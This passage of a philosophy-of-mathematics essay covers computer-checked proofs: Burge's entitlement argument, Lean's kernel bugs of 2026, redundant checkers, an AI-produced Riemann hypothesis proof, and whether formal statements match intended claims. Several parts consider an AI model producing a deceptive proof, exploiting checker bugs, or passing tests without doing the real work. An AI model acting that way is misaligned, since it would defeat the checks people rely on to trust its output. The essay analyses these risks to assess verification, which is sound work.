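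Even if someone could have checked the computer's part of the proof by hand in five years, their result would have deserved less confidence than the program's. As a rough estimate, suppose a careful person makes one mistake in every 10,000 colourings. The chance of getting through all 199,291 colourings of a 14-country ring without a mistake is then 0.9999^199,291, or about two in a billion.

A proof can therefore be reliable without giving a priori knowledge. The logician Dag Prawitz, whose view Secco and Pereira describe, agrees with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only empirically. He adds that a computer's report of a proof may be more trustworthy than a person's.

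### Burge on memory and computers

Tyler Burge argued against the claim that people who believe the theorem must rely on the premise that programs are reliable. His 1998 paper *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* compares computer programs with human memory, a comparison that Duede and Davey explain and defend in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof needs a lemma, a smaller result, remembers that she has already proved it, and goes on. If she were relying on the premise that her memory is reliable, her theorem would rest on a claim about her brain, and almost every mathematical proof would be empirical.

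Burge denies that she relies on any such premise. She infers the lemma from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers it. Mathematical papers therefore do not list their authors' memories among their assumptions.

Her right to rely on her memory is an entitlement. She has it without needing evidence that her memory is reliable, but she can lose it if she gets evidence to the contrary. Burge extends the idea to whatever people use to reason, including their eyesight when they read a proof. "Resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed," he writes. Trusting a thermometer is different because it involves more than reasoning.

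People can lose an entitlement to rely on a result, as happened in 1971. Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the four-colour theorem would follow if one particular configuration passed the most mechanical test of reducibility. Heinrich Heesch, who had spent decades on the problem, recognised the configuration from his own list of those that had passed. On Burge's view, Heesch could reasonably rely on that list. Shimamoto asked for another check anyway, and after 26 hours the computer showed that the configuration did not pass, so nobody was entitled to rely on that entry any longer.

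Burge argues that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer as they relied on memory. The program worked through the cases as they would have, only faster and without fatigue. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent to its users. At any moment, Appel and Haken could in principle have said which configuration it was checking and what stage of the test it had reached. They inferred the result from the reasoning the computer had carried out for them, so they did not need the premise that programs are reliable. If they had learned that the machine was faulty, they would no longer have been entitled to rely on it.

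Duede and Davey describe the program as checking that 1,834 maps can be coloured with four colours. In fact, it had to show that colourings of the ring around each map extend inwards. Merely colouring small maps would have added nothing, because mathematicians already knew by 1968 that four colours are enough for every map of up to 40 countries. Duede and Davey's argument survives this correction, since the actual test is just as mechanical. It also survives a qualification they note themselves, that the program's output needs the human part of the proof before it yields the theorem.

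The other correction concerns how well Appel and Haken understood their software. They recall that by 1975 they could no longer predict the course of an earlier program, which searched for unavoidable lists, and that its strategies were often cleverer than theirs. It was already somewhat opaque to them, but they abandoned it when it proved too hard to modify and did that part of the final proof by hand. The theorem does depend on the reducibility programs, which were routine.

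### Opaque machines and transparent checkers

A neural network does not carry out its user's reasoning in this way. Burge discusses a mathematical genius whose explanations are so obscure that nobody can follow them. If the genius has almost always been right, that record gives other people good inductive grounds for believing the next announcement. They do not have the a priori entitlement that Appel and Haken had, because they do not grasp the reasoning.

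Duede and Davey apply this to a hypothetical neural network. A mathematician trains it on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines and can represent maps. Some of these graphs need only four colours and others need more. The network then classifies a new set of graphs correctly. When the mathematician gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, it classifies them all as four-colourable. The mathematician knows which graph the network is processing but not how it evaluates the graph. Nobody can say that the network has carried out the mathematician's reasoning, so its results give only inductive support.

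The example is more damaging to the network than Duede and Davey suggest. A map always corresponds to a planar graph, one that can be drawn without any lines crossing. Nobody has found a planar graph that needs five colours, because a single one would have refuted the conjecture, so all the training examples that need more than four colours must be non-planar. A network could learn to answer "four-colourable" for every planar graph, score perfectly in testing, and then give the same answer for all 1,834 cases without checking whether four colours are enough for any of them. The user of a transparent program would notice this at once, but the user of the network would see only the perfect score.

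If the network instead picked out one graph as needing five colours, and a mathematician confirmed this by hand, the mathematician would know a priori that the theorem was false, but that knowledge would come from the hand check. Duede and Davey's first main claim, which they draw from such cases, is that people can get a priori mathematical knowledge directly from a computer's output only if what the computer is doing is mathematically transparent to them. An opaque machine can still supply a proof or an example for people to check.

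They put the 512-point cap set in this category because, they say, a mathematician can easily check it. But checking it by hand would take months, so in practice people rely on a short program. The cap set therefore fits better under Duede and Davey's second main claim.

Suppose a language model produces a mathematical statement and a file containing a formal proof of it from accepted axioms. The proof is too long for anyone to read, so a person writes a program that verifies each step. At any moment the person could say something like "the computer is now checking inference 15435" and name the rule that inference is supposed to follow. The program finds no errors. By Burge's argument, the person is entitled, a priori, to believe that the file contains a correct proof. If it does, the statement is true. So the person knows a priori that the statement is true, although nobody understands how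 the model found the proof and nobody will ever read it.

The argument requires the checker, rather than the source, to be transparent. Its conclusion would hold even if the language model had produced the file by luck or with the intention to deceive. If the model outputs the result but cannot supply the proof, its users again have only inductive grounds for believing the result.

The comparison with memory is looser here than in Burge's original case. The mathematician who remembers her lemma infers it from reasoning she once went through, whereas the person using the checker never had the reasoning and infers the statement from the fact that a proof of it exists. That inference is itself mathematical and can be a priori, but it also assumes that whatever follows from these axioms by these rules is true. The person also has to know that the formal statement means what they think it means.

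### Whether testing makes the knowledge empirical

Duede and Davey reply that testing a program only establishes that the machine can carry out people's reasoning. Nobody would rely on a new program without such tests, and tests are observations, but once people are confident that it can carry out the reasoning, their ground for believing the theorem is the reasoning itself. Similarly, an eye test may show that a reader can tell a 3 from an 8, but it is not one of her reasons for believing a theorem whose proof she then reads.

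This reply is less convincing for programs than for memory and eyesight, which people rely on long before anybody tests them. New programs usually contain mistakes, and programmers know it. By Burge's own standard, this knowledge is contrary evidence that removes the entitlement to rely on a new program until testing restores it. Duede and Davey say that Appel and Haken only needed to have no reason to think their computer was malfunctioning, but people do have such a reason when a program is untested.

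Philosophers disagree about whether evidence that merely removes a doubt becomes part of a person's grounds, but either answer applies to long human proofs as much as to computer proofs. Mathematicians know that long proofs often contain errors, and Kempe's lasted eleven years, so they reread their work and send it to referees. If the testing of a program counts among the grounds for a theorem, this rereading and refereeing should count too, which makes much of traditional mathematics partly empirical, as Detlefsen and Luker hold. Someone who, with Burge, excludes the testing should also exclude the refereeing. Neither position supports Tymoczko's view that mathematics became empirical in 1976.

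Proving a program correct can reduce the amount of testing it needs. In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that mathematicians prove the four-colour program correct and have a proof-checking program check that proof. Georges Gonthier did something close to this in 2004 with the proof assistant Coq, which verified some sixty thousand lines of formal proof. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier writes that Appel and Haken's triumph had "a hint of defeat", since they had got a computer to do the proof for them. His own work gave the computer more to do, but people no longer had to trust a separate program for each part of the argument. They still had to trust Coq's kernel and the machine that ran it, because a proof that a program is correct does not show that the chip is working.

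### Whether a checker must work as a person would

Duede and Davey imagine a checker that works exactly as a human would, but few useful programs do. To check the cap set, a person would probably look up each third point in a sorted list. A programmer would more likely store the points in a table where each can be found in a single step, using arithmetic that nobody would bother to do on paper. The faster program is no less trustworthy, because the programmer can prove that it gives the same answer as the slower one.

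It is also unclear which human the checker is supposed to resemble. Mathematicians who referee a paper skip obvious steps and concentrate on the ideas that seem risky. A program that verifies every inference is more like a patient student in a logic class. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami 2019) describes a standard view on which calling a proof rigorous means that somebody could turn it into a formal proof by routine steps. If this is right, the difference does not matter, because the checker verifies directly what a referee verifies by skilled judgement. Hamami notes that many philosophers of mathematics reject the standard view, and they therefore have less reason to think that the program is doing a mathematician's job.

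Duede and Davey could require only that somebody understand why the program would accept only correct proofs. Their argument needs no more than this, and the program does not have to imitate anyone to meet the condition. This weaker condition still excludes the network that classified 1,834 graphs, because nobody can explain why its verdicts should be true. It would admit a neural network if somebody proved that the network always gave the right answer. That seems reasonable, since the objection to the first network was not that it is a neural network.

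### Users who have not read the code

Appel and Haken knew what their program did. But most people who run a proof checker have never looked at its code, so the checker is opaque to them by Humphreys's definition. Duede and Davey say the program must be transparent "to us", which could mean to each user or to mathematicians in general.

If it means each user, very few people gain a priori knowledge from a checker. If two colleagues ran the same program on the same file, but only one had studied the program, only that one would know the theorem a priori. The other would have an inductive reason to believe it, based on the checker's reputation. This reading is consistent, but it makes the second main claim much less interesting, because that claim was supposed to show that mathematicians can gain a priori knowledge from proofs they cannot read.

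If it means mathematicians in general, a user who has not read the code depends on those who have. The user's belief then rests partly on testimony, and whether testimony can pass on a priori knowledge is a separate question. Burge's wording is less demanding than Duede and Davey's. He says that people are entitled to accept "intelligible presentations-as-true", which seems to require them to understand the printout, not the program. But on that reading it is hard to see why the obscure genius fails, since "this theorem is true" is intelligible.

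The stricter reading therefore fits the argument better. A user who has not read the code can have excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but not the same grounds as Appel and Haken. The user can often acquire those grounds with some work. Appel remarked in 1984 (quoted by Secco and Pereira) that worried readers could easily write their own checking program and retype the data. Readers who did so would know exactly what their program was doing.

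## What a proof-checking program establishes

Readers who took up Appel's suggestion would have written a checking program for one theorem and had little use for it afterwards. A proof assistant uses a single checker for every theorem stated in its language, so many users can examine and test the same program for years. The checker can also be far simpler than the software that finds proofs.

### Finding a proof and checking it

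Take a toy system that contains only the number 0 and a symbol S, meaning "the number after". In this system 1 is S0, 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. Two rules define addition:

- Rule A: x + 0 = x
- Rule B: x + Sy = S(x + y)

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 takes three steps:

1. SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0), by rule B with x = SS0 and y = S0.
2. S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0), by rule B with x = SS0 and y = 0.
3. SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0, by rule A with x = SS0.

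To check step 1, a program substitutes SS0 for x and S0 for y in rule B and compares the result with the step, symbol by symbol. It checks the other two steps the same way, except that in those steps the rule changes only the part in brackets. Then it confirms that each step starts where the previous one ended, and that the chain runs from 2 + 2 to 4.

A program that searches for the proof must choose which rule to apply and where. The rules also work backwards, so a badly designed search could turn 0 into 0 + 0, then into 0 + 0 + 0, and never stop. That only wastes time. If the search proposes a last step that ends in SSSSS0, the comparison fails and the checker rejects the supposed proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

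Lean divides the work in the same way. People or AI systems write short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an expression. Each tactic runs a search program, which fills in the detailed steps by whatever method its programmers chose, and the kernel then checks the completed proof. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a guide to a small proof assistant, states as its first law that a session succeeds only if the checker accepts a complete proof of the statement the user originally set. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who created Automath, one of the earliest proof assistants.

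### What users still have to trust

A kernel's approval establishes that a statement follows from certain axioms, provided that the kernel and the machine work correctly and that people ran the check properly.

Lean has three standard axioms. Roughly, they let users treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat related objects as equal when forming a new collection from them. A file can add more axioms, including the theorem it is supposed to prove, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

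The axioms belong to a logic called type theory, in which a proof is an expression and the kernel computes which statement that expression proves. Most mathematicians learned set theory instead, but Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result of Benjamin Werner's that standard set theory translates into this kind of logic. A version of the logic also translates back into set theory, if set theory is given extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

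The kernel is a program, so it may contain mistakes. Mario Carneiro, who wrote a second kernel for Lean, explains in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false, are rare and tend to be in places the developer never thought to test. He concludes that Lean needs separately written checkers.

Even a flawless kernel can give a wrong result if the processor or other software it depends on fails. A compiler translates the kernel into machine instructions, other software manages its memory, and a library does arithmetic on large numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the developers now require a recent version of that library because bugs in older ones could, in rare cases, make Lean accept something false.

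The procedure matters because a Lean project can run code while a computer compiles it, and that code could interfere with the check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes his precautions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. When Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A stricter procedure exports the finished proof to a data file that cannot run code, then gives that file to the checkers.

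### The scale of machine-written proofs

Anthropic's proof was large because AI systems can now write formal proofs much faster than people. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. That is roughly 100 lines per person per working day. Anthropic's Fermat project, announced on 4 September 2026, produced 13 million lines in 11 days, or more than a million a day.

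Line count is a crude measure, since AI systems write long-winded proofs. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that had about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. Even the pruned proof is too long for most people to read. By comparison, Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that more than 700 people have built since 2017, has about 2.5 million lines.

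In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He says the current way of running separate checkers will not work at that size.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges, and mathematicians extend it in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, the hypothesis would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

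On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note in which he wrote that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's language model, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the note. The work ran from 6 October to 16 November and started from Stepanov's method, which uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity to prove a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the whole numbers, and Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it.

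Alpöge published no readable paper. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He released only the 17 million lines of Lean code, which fill 175,187 files and contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments. Someone reading one line every half minute, full-time, would need about 70 years to finish.

Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to check the proof of a major result. They took about a day to check the Riemann hypothesis proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement on the Lean community blog, expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

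The statement follows four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier: is the formal statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid or does it depend on an error in the checker? The theorem is Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it states that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge and Claude did not have to write this formal statement themselves, because David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

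Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks as he ran them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, covers the Riemann hypothesis and four further theorems, including the corresponding statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. By the evening of the release he had these results:

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
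|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Missing or broken parts | No errors in 175,187 files |
| List the axioms | Hidden assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | Identical, byte for byte |
| Recheck every file with Lean's official kernel | Proofs that bypass the kernel | Accepted |
| Run nanoda, a separate kernel in Rust | Errors in the official kernel | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
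| Run lean4lean, Carneiro's kernel | Errors in the official kernel | Accepted, after a higher time limit for five files |
| Run con-leche, a kernel with its own correctness proof | Errors in a kernel's code or in Lean's logic | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Match the theorems against separately prepared statements | Proof of a different theorem | All five match |

Sutherland ran nanoda and con-leche on the exported data file of about 62 gigabytes. According to the joint statement, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file, so a faulty chip in one machine cannot explain the result. The statement also lists con-ron, a second kernel with a correctness proof, among the programs that accepted the file.

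The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but Maier wrote that this run was still going on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy matters little because the official kernel had already accepted every compiled file, and other kernels had accepted the export.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo for people to read, appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Alpöge's proof was far longer and came with no explanation, but readers could have a program check all of it.

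### The errors of summer 2026

Four months earlier, Lean's official kernel had accepted a proof of a false statement. A checker that accepts even one such proof is worthless until somebody repairs it, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If it accepts a proof that 0 = 1, it will also accept proofs of both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

The false proof concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

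De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated errors. The official kernel omitted a check on a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, an error its maintainers had already fixed in the current version. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers proposed a repair within an hour and released a corrected version the same day, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records. The episode provided no evidence for or against the Collatz conjecture.

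It was also not the only error that summer:

- On 22 July the developers had fixed an error that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model. The recommended way of checking proofs from untrusted sources was not vulnerable to it, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).
- In the days after the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. De Moura writes that nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), which came out on 10 August, includes the repairs.
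- On 14 September the developers released repairs for three more errors that Selsam had reported, two in the kernel and one in the software that manages its memory. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of these errors.

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, had taken a harsher view on 30 July in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing complete proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare does not work either.

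The first batch of errors Selsam found partly answers Paulson, since nanoda caught them. But Selsam was looking for mistakes, and Paulson could still say that no independent checker had saved a user from accepting a false theorem in ordinary work. The September error is a bigger problem for de Moura than the Collatz case, because the official kernel and nanoda seem to have contained the same mistake. In the Collatz case, users with a current version of nanoda would have avoided the false disproof.

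Paulson's remedy is a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining complicated kinds of data, and the Collatz error was in that part of it. Isabelle and similar systems construct such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. This takes much more work, and Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He is probably right that a smaller kernel has fewer places for errors. But his systems usually keep no complete proof, so a doubter has to rerun the author's files, whereas Alpöge's doubters could check an inert file with a program of their choice.

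The Lean developers kept the large kernel but added defensive tests to it. In October they also began shipping four other kernels with Lean, along with a command that runs them all inside a sandbox. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares how they perform on the same test proofs. One of them, con-agua, is written in assembly language, which is close enough to the processor's own instructions that it needs no ordinary compiler.

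### Who checks the checker?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process of reading it, discussing it, simplifying it and using it in their own work. The three thought nobody would do this for the long, tedious proofs involved in verifying programs, so a computer's verification should not carry the same weight.

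Their objection leads to a regress when applied to proof checkers. People who accept a theorem because a checker approved its proof need a reason to trust the checker. Somebody could prove the checker correct, but that proof would be too long and detailed to read with confidence, so another program would have to check it. People would then need a reason to trust that program too.

Breitner took this regress a step further with con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under his close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, set theory contains a structure in which all of them are true. No structure can make a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. This rules out contradictions caused by flaws in Lean's logic or by mistakes in con-leche's code.

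An error in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche give wrong results. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. De Moura argues that Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to share a bug.

The regress remains because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so the evidence for con-leche depends on the kernel that people use it to check. The proof also assumes that the set theory it uses is free of contradictions. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

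The circle is less worrying than it sounds because, according to the Lean developers, all three of September's errors needed a deliberately constructed input. An honest mistake in con-leche's correctness proof would therefore be very unlikely to slip past the official kernel. Somebody would have had to look for a flaw in the kernel and build the proof around it.

Claude helped to write both con-leche and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a reader might ask whether it could have made the proof exploit a bug in con-leche. Breitner writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. This is some reassurance, but the other kernels are better evidence, because people wrote the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, and all three also accepted the proof.

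Hales's point about set theory shows where the regress can reasonably stop. If Lean's logic contained a contradiction, the translation would carry it into set theory with the extra axioms, which would also be a problem for set theorists. Doubts about the axioms are therefore no special reason to distrust computer-checked proofs. Werner's result covers a close relative of Lean's logic rather than Lean's exact version, but con-leche's correctness proof covers most of the difference.

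De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read proofs like Alpöge's. But they were thinking about proofs that each concern a single program, whereas a kernel checks every proof in its language. People read kernels, attack them, rewrite them in other languages and compare the results, which is much the same social process that the three described. People doing this with help from AI systems found the errors of summer 2026. In Burge's terms, the Collatz disproof removed any entitlement to rely on the July version of the kernel alone, and users needed the repairs and the additional checks to regain it.

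Multiplying the checkers' error rates gives far too small a figure for the chance that they will all accept a false proof when somebody is searching for a combination of errors that will work. If each of four checkers had one chance in a hundred of accepting a particular false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance that all four would accept it would be one in a hundred million. But lean4lean had the Collatz error because it copies part of the official kernel's design. The Collatz disproof also combined unrelated errors. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

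Alpöge's proof could be invalid only if the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron were all wrong about it, and on dozens of machines. Maier reports that Sutherland told *Scientific American* the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". That judgement is reasonable, and there is better reason to trust this proof than most long proofs that only people have checked, as the mistakes in the hand-made part of Appel and Haken's proof suggest.

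"Checked in Lean" does not always mean this much. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. A month later Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically answered Buzzard's four questions for many of these papers. He saw no reason to think the tests would fail. But until somebody ran them, readers of those papers had much weaker grounds for belief than readers of Sutherland's log.

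## Whether the checked statement says what people mean

A kernel can help with all of Buzzard's four questions about an AI-written proof except whether the formal statement is the right one. Statement fidelity is the match between that statement and the ordinary mathematical claim that people want it to express. A very small mistake can make the statement express a different claim.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

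Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean compiles the two lines anyway, because they only define a statement, and a false statement can be grammatical. Anyone could disprove this one at once by supplying the zeros, and every kernel would correctly accept the disproof. A careless reader could then mistake that for a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

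A kernel receives only a formal statement and a proof. It has no record of what Fermat claimed or what the user had in mind, so even a better kernel could not check that the statement matches. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that users can easily define a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove something that is not the Riemann hypothesis. They can even redefine the natural numbers, so that a different statement looks exactly like Fermat's.

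Mistakes are harder to spot in less familiar definitions. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that depends on one of Lean's conventions. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A Lean version of the textbook would therefore set N = 0, and users could prove facts about N even though no number meets the textbook's definition.

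### Fetzer's regress

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof about a program can establish how a physical machine will behave, because proofs relate formal objects and a machine is not one. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, apply his argument to mathematics. Let S be a formal statement and Q the question that mathematicians have been asking. The argument then runs:

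1. A program can prove that two things match only if it has both of them in a formal language.
2. Q is not in a formal language. Mathematicians pass it on through papers, seminars, examples and usage.
3. So before a program can compare S with Q, somebody must write a formal version of Q, called S′.
4. Whether S′ matches Q is the same kind of question as whether S does.
5. The chain therefore either goes on for ever or ends when a person judges, without a proof, that some formal statement means what mathematicians mean by Q.

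Kallel and El Louadi conclude that nobody can mechanise the checking of fidelity, even in principle. The five steps support only the weaker claim that nobody can formally *prove* fidelity. Without S′, a language model can still compare a conjecture in English with a statement in Lean and report that they differ, as a bilingual reader would.

Like the model, a mathematician may be wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how critics objected to a paper on quantum games and later withdrew the objection. The paper's formula contained the probability of failing a round, written as a letter with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the critics had refuted a formula that contained the probability of succeeding instead.

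Kallel and El Louadi point out that researchers can score translating programs only against pairs of statements that people have already matched, so human judgement sets the standard. But this does not mean that a person must judge every new statement, just as an agency can know that its translators are good without retranslating every document.

How well machines judge fidelity therefore has to be tested, and the early results are poor. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, relying mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who then read the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta's paper claimed success on 56 percent of the target statements. He could not find a single one of those statements without a fatal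 error.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that if x + y = n in the textbook example is replaced with an arbitrary polynomial equation in at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can tell in every case whether the textbook has defined a number, and so whether there is anything to translate. This remains true even for a program that can solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program will ever stop. The theorem is correct, but it concerns a translator that must handle every case. People cannot settle every case either, and a program may decline to answer. Programs now find important proofs, although logicians have known since 1936 that no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof.

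Sometimes Q has no settled meaning. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. Euler had no precise definition of such a solid. The formula gives 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it, and mathematicians took about a century to agree on which solids to exclude. DeMillo and Lipton treat this as a warning about formal definitions, but it seems at least as good an argument for them, because a formal proof would have failed on any definition that admitted picture frames, and its author would have had to ask why.

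People have to decide what the words of a conjecture mean, and a fallible person or program has to check whether the formal statement matches that meaning. How much work this takes depends mainly on the definitions.

### How much there is to read

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed very little work to confirm that the formal statement said what people meant, because it used Mathlib's short statement, whose definitions people had already examined for other purposes.

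OpenAI's release of 1 August 2026 was less convenient to check. It contained ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs, and OpenAI put the statements in separate files so that readers could find them. Kallel and El Louadi measured those files at 56,901 bytes, or 0.263 percent of the released Lean text. That is perhaps thirty printed pages, but the 38 theorem statements in them depend on 218 definitions that OpenAI's system wrote itself rather than taking from Mathlib.

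The statement about non-sofic groups needs only three definitions. The one about the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given point, needs forty, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The result is that this problem is hard, and what that means depends on how the development defines "hard". OpenAI's records list the whole development as "agent-reviewed", but Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this does not rule out that a person read the statements.

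They recommend using library definitions where they exist, but often there are none. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which are finite groups of a certain basic kind. The theorem is that every such group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in October 2026. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

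A statement can differ from what was intended even when its definitions are good. Kallel and El Louadi describe a slip in Thomas Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely equal spheres can fill space. Hales bounded the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where the number c could depend on the packing. In 2017 N. Scharf observed that the intended statement needs one c that works for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a c". For any one packing, c/r still approaches zero as r grows, so the slip does not undermine the conjecture itself.

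The most common problem in OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts was easier to see: the checked statement did not match the paper's claim. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the proposition that Lean checked, the theorem in the paper and the achievement that the company advertises. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code and reports that the code for about 38 of them, or 13 percent, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The headline theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard thinks is impressive but is not the conjecture.

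OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so these cases are not hidden errors. They would mislead only readers who saw that a paper came with Lean code and did not check what the code covered. Some results came with no Lean code. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), for example, lists code for a counterexample to Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture but not for the proof of the Hilbert–Smith conjecture. DeMillo and Lipton cite an OpenAI count of 162 papers verified in Lean, far fewer than 290, presumably because the two counts use different criteria.

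OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking catches such errors. About 55 percent of the papers had no code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

One of the ten August results disproved a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. A critic quickly argued that Lean had not checked what OpenAI said it had.

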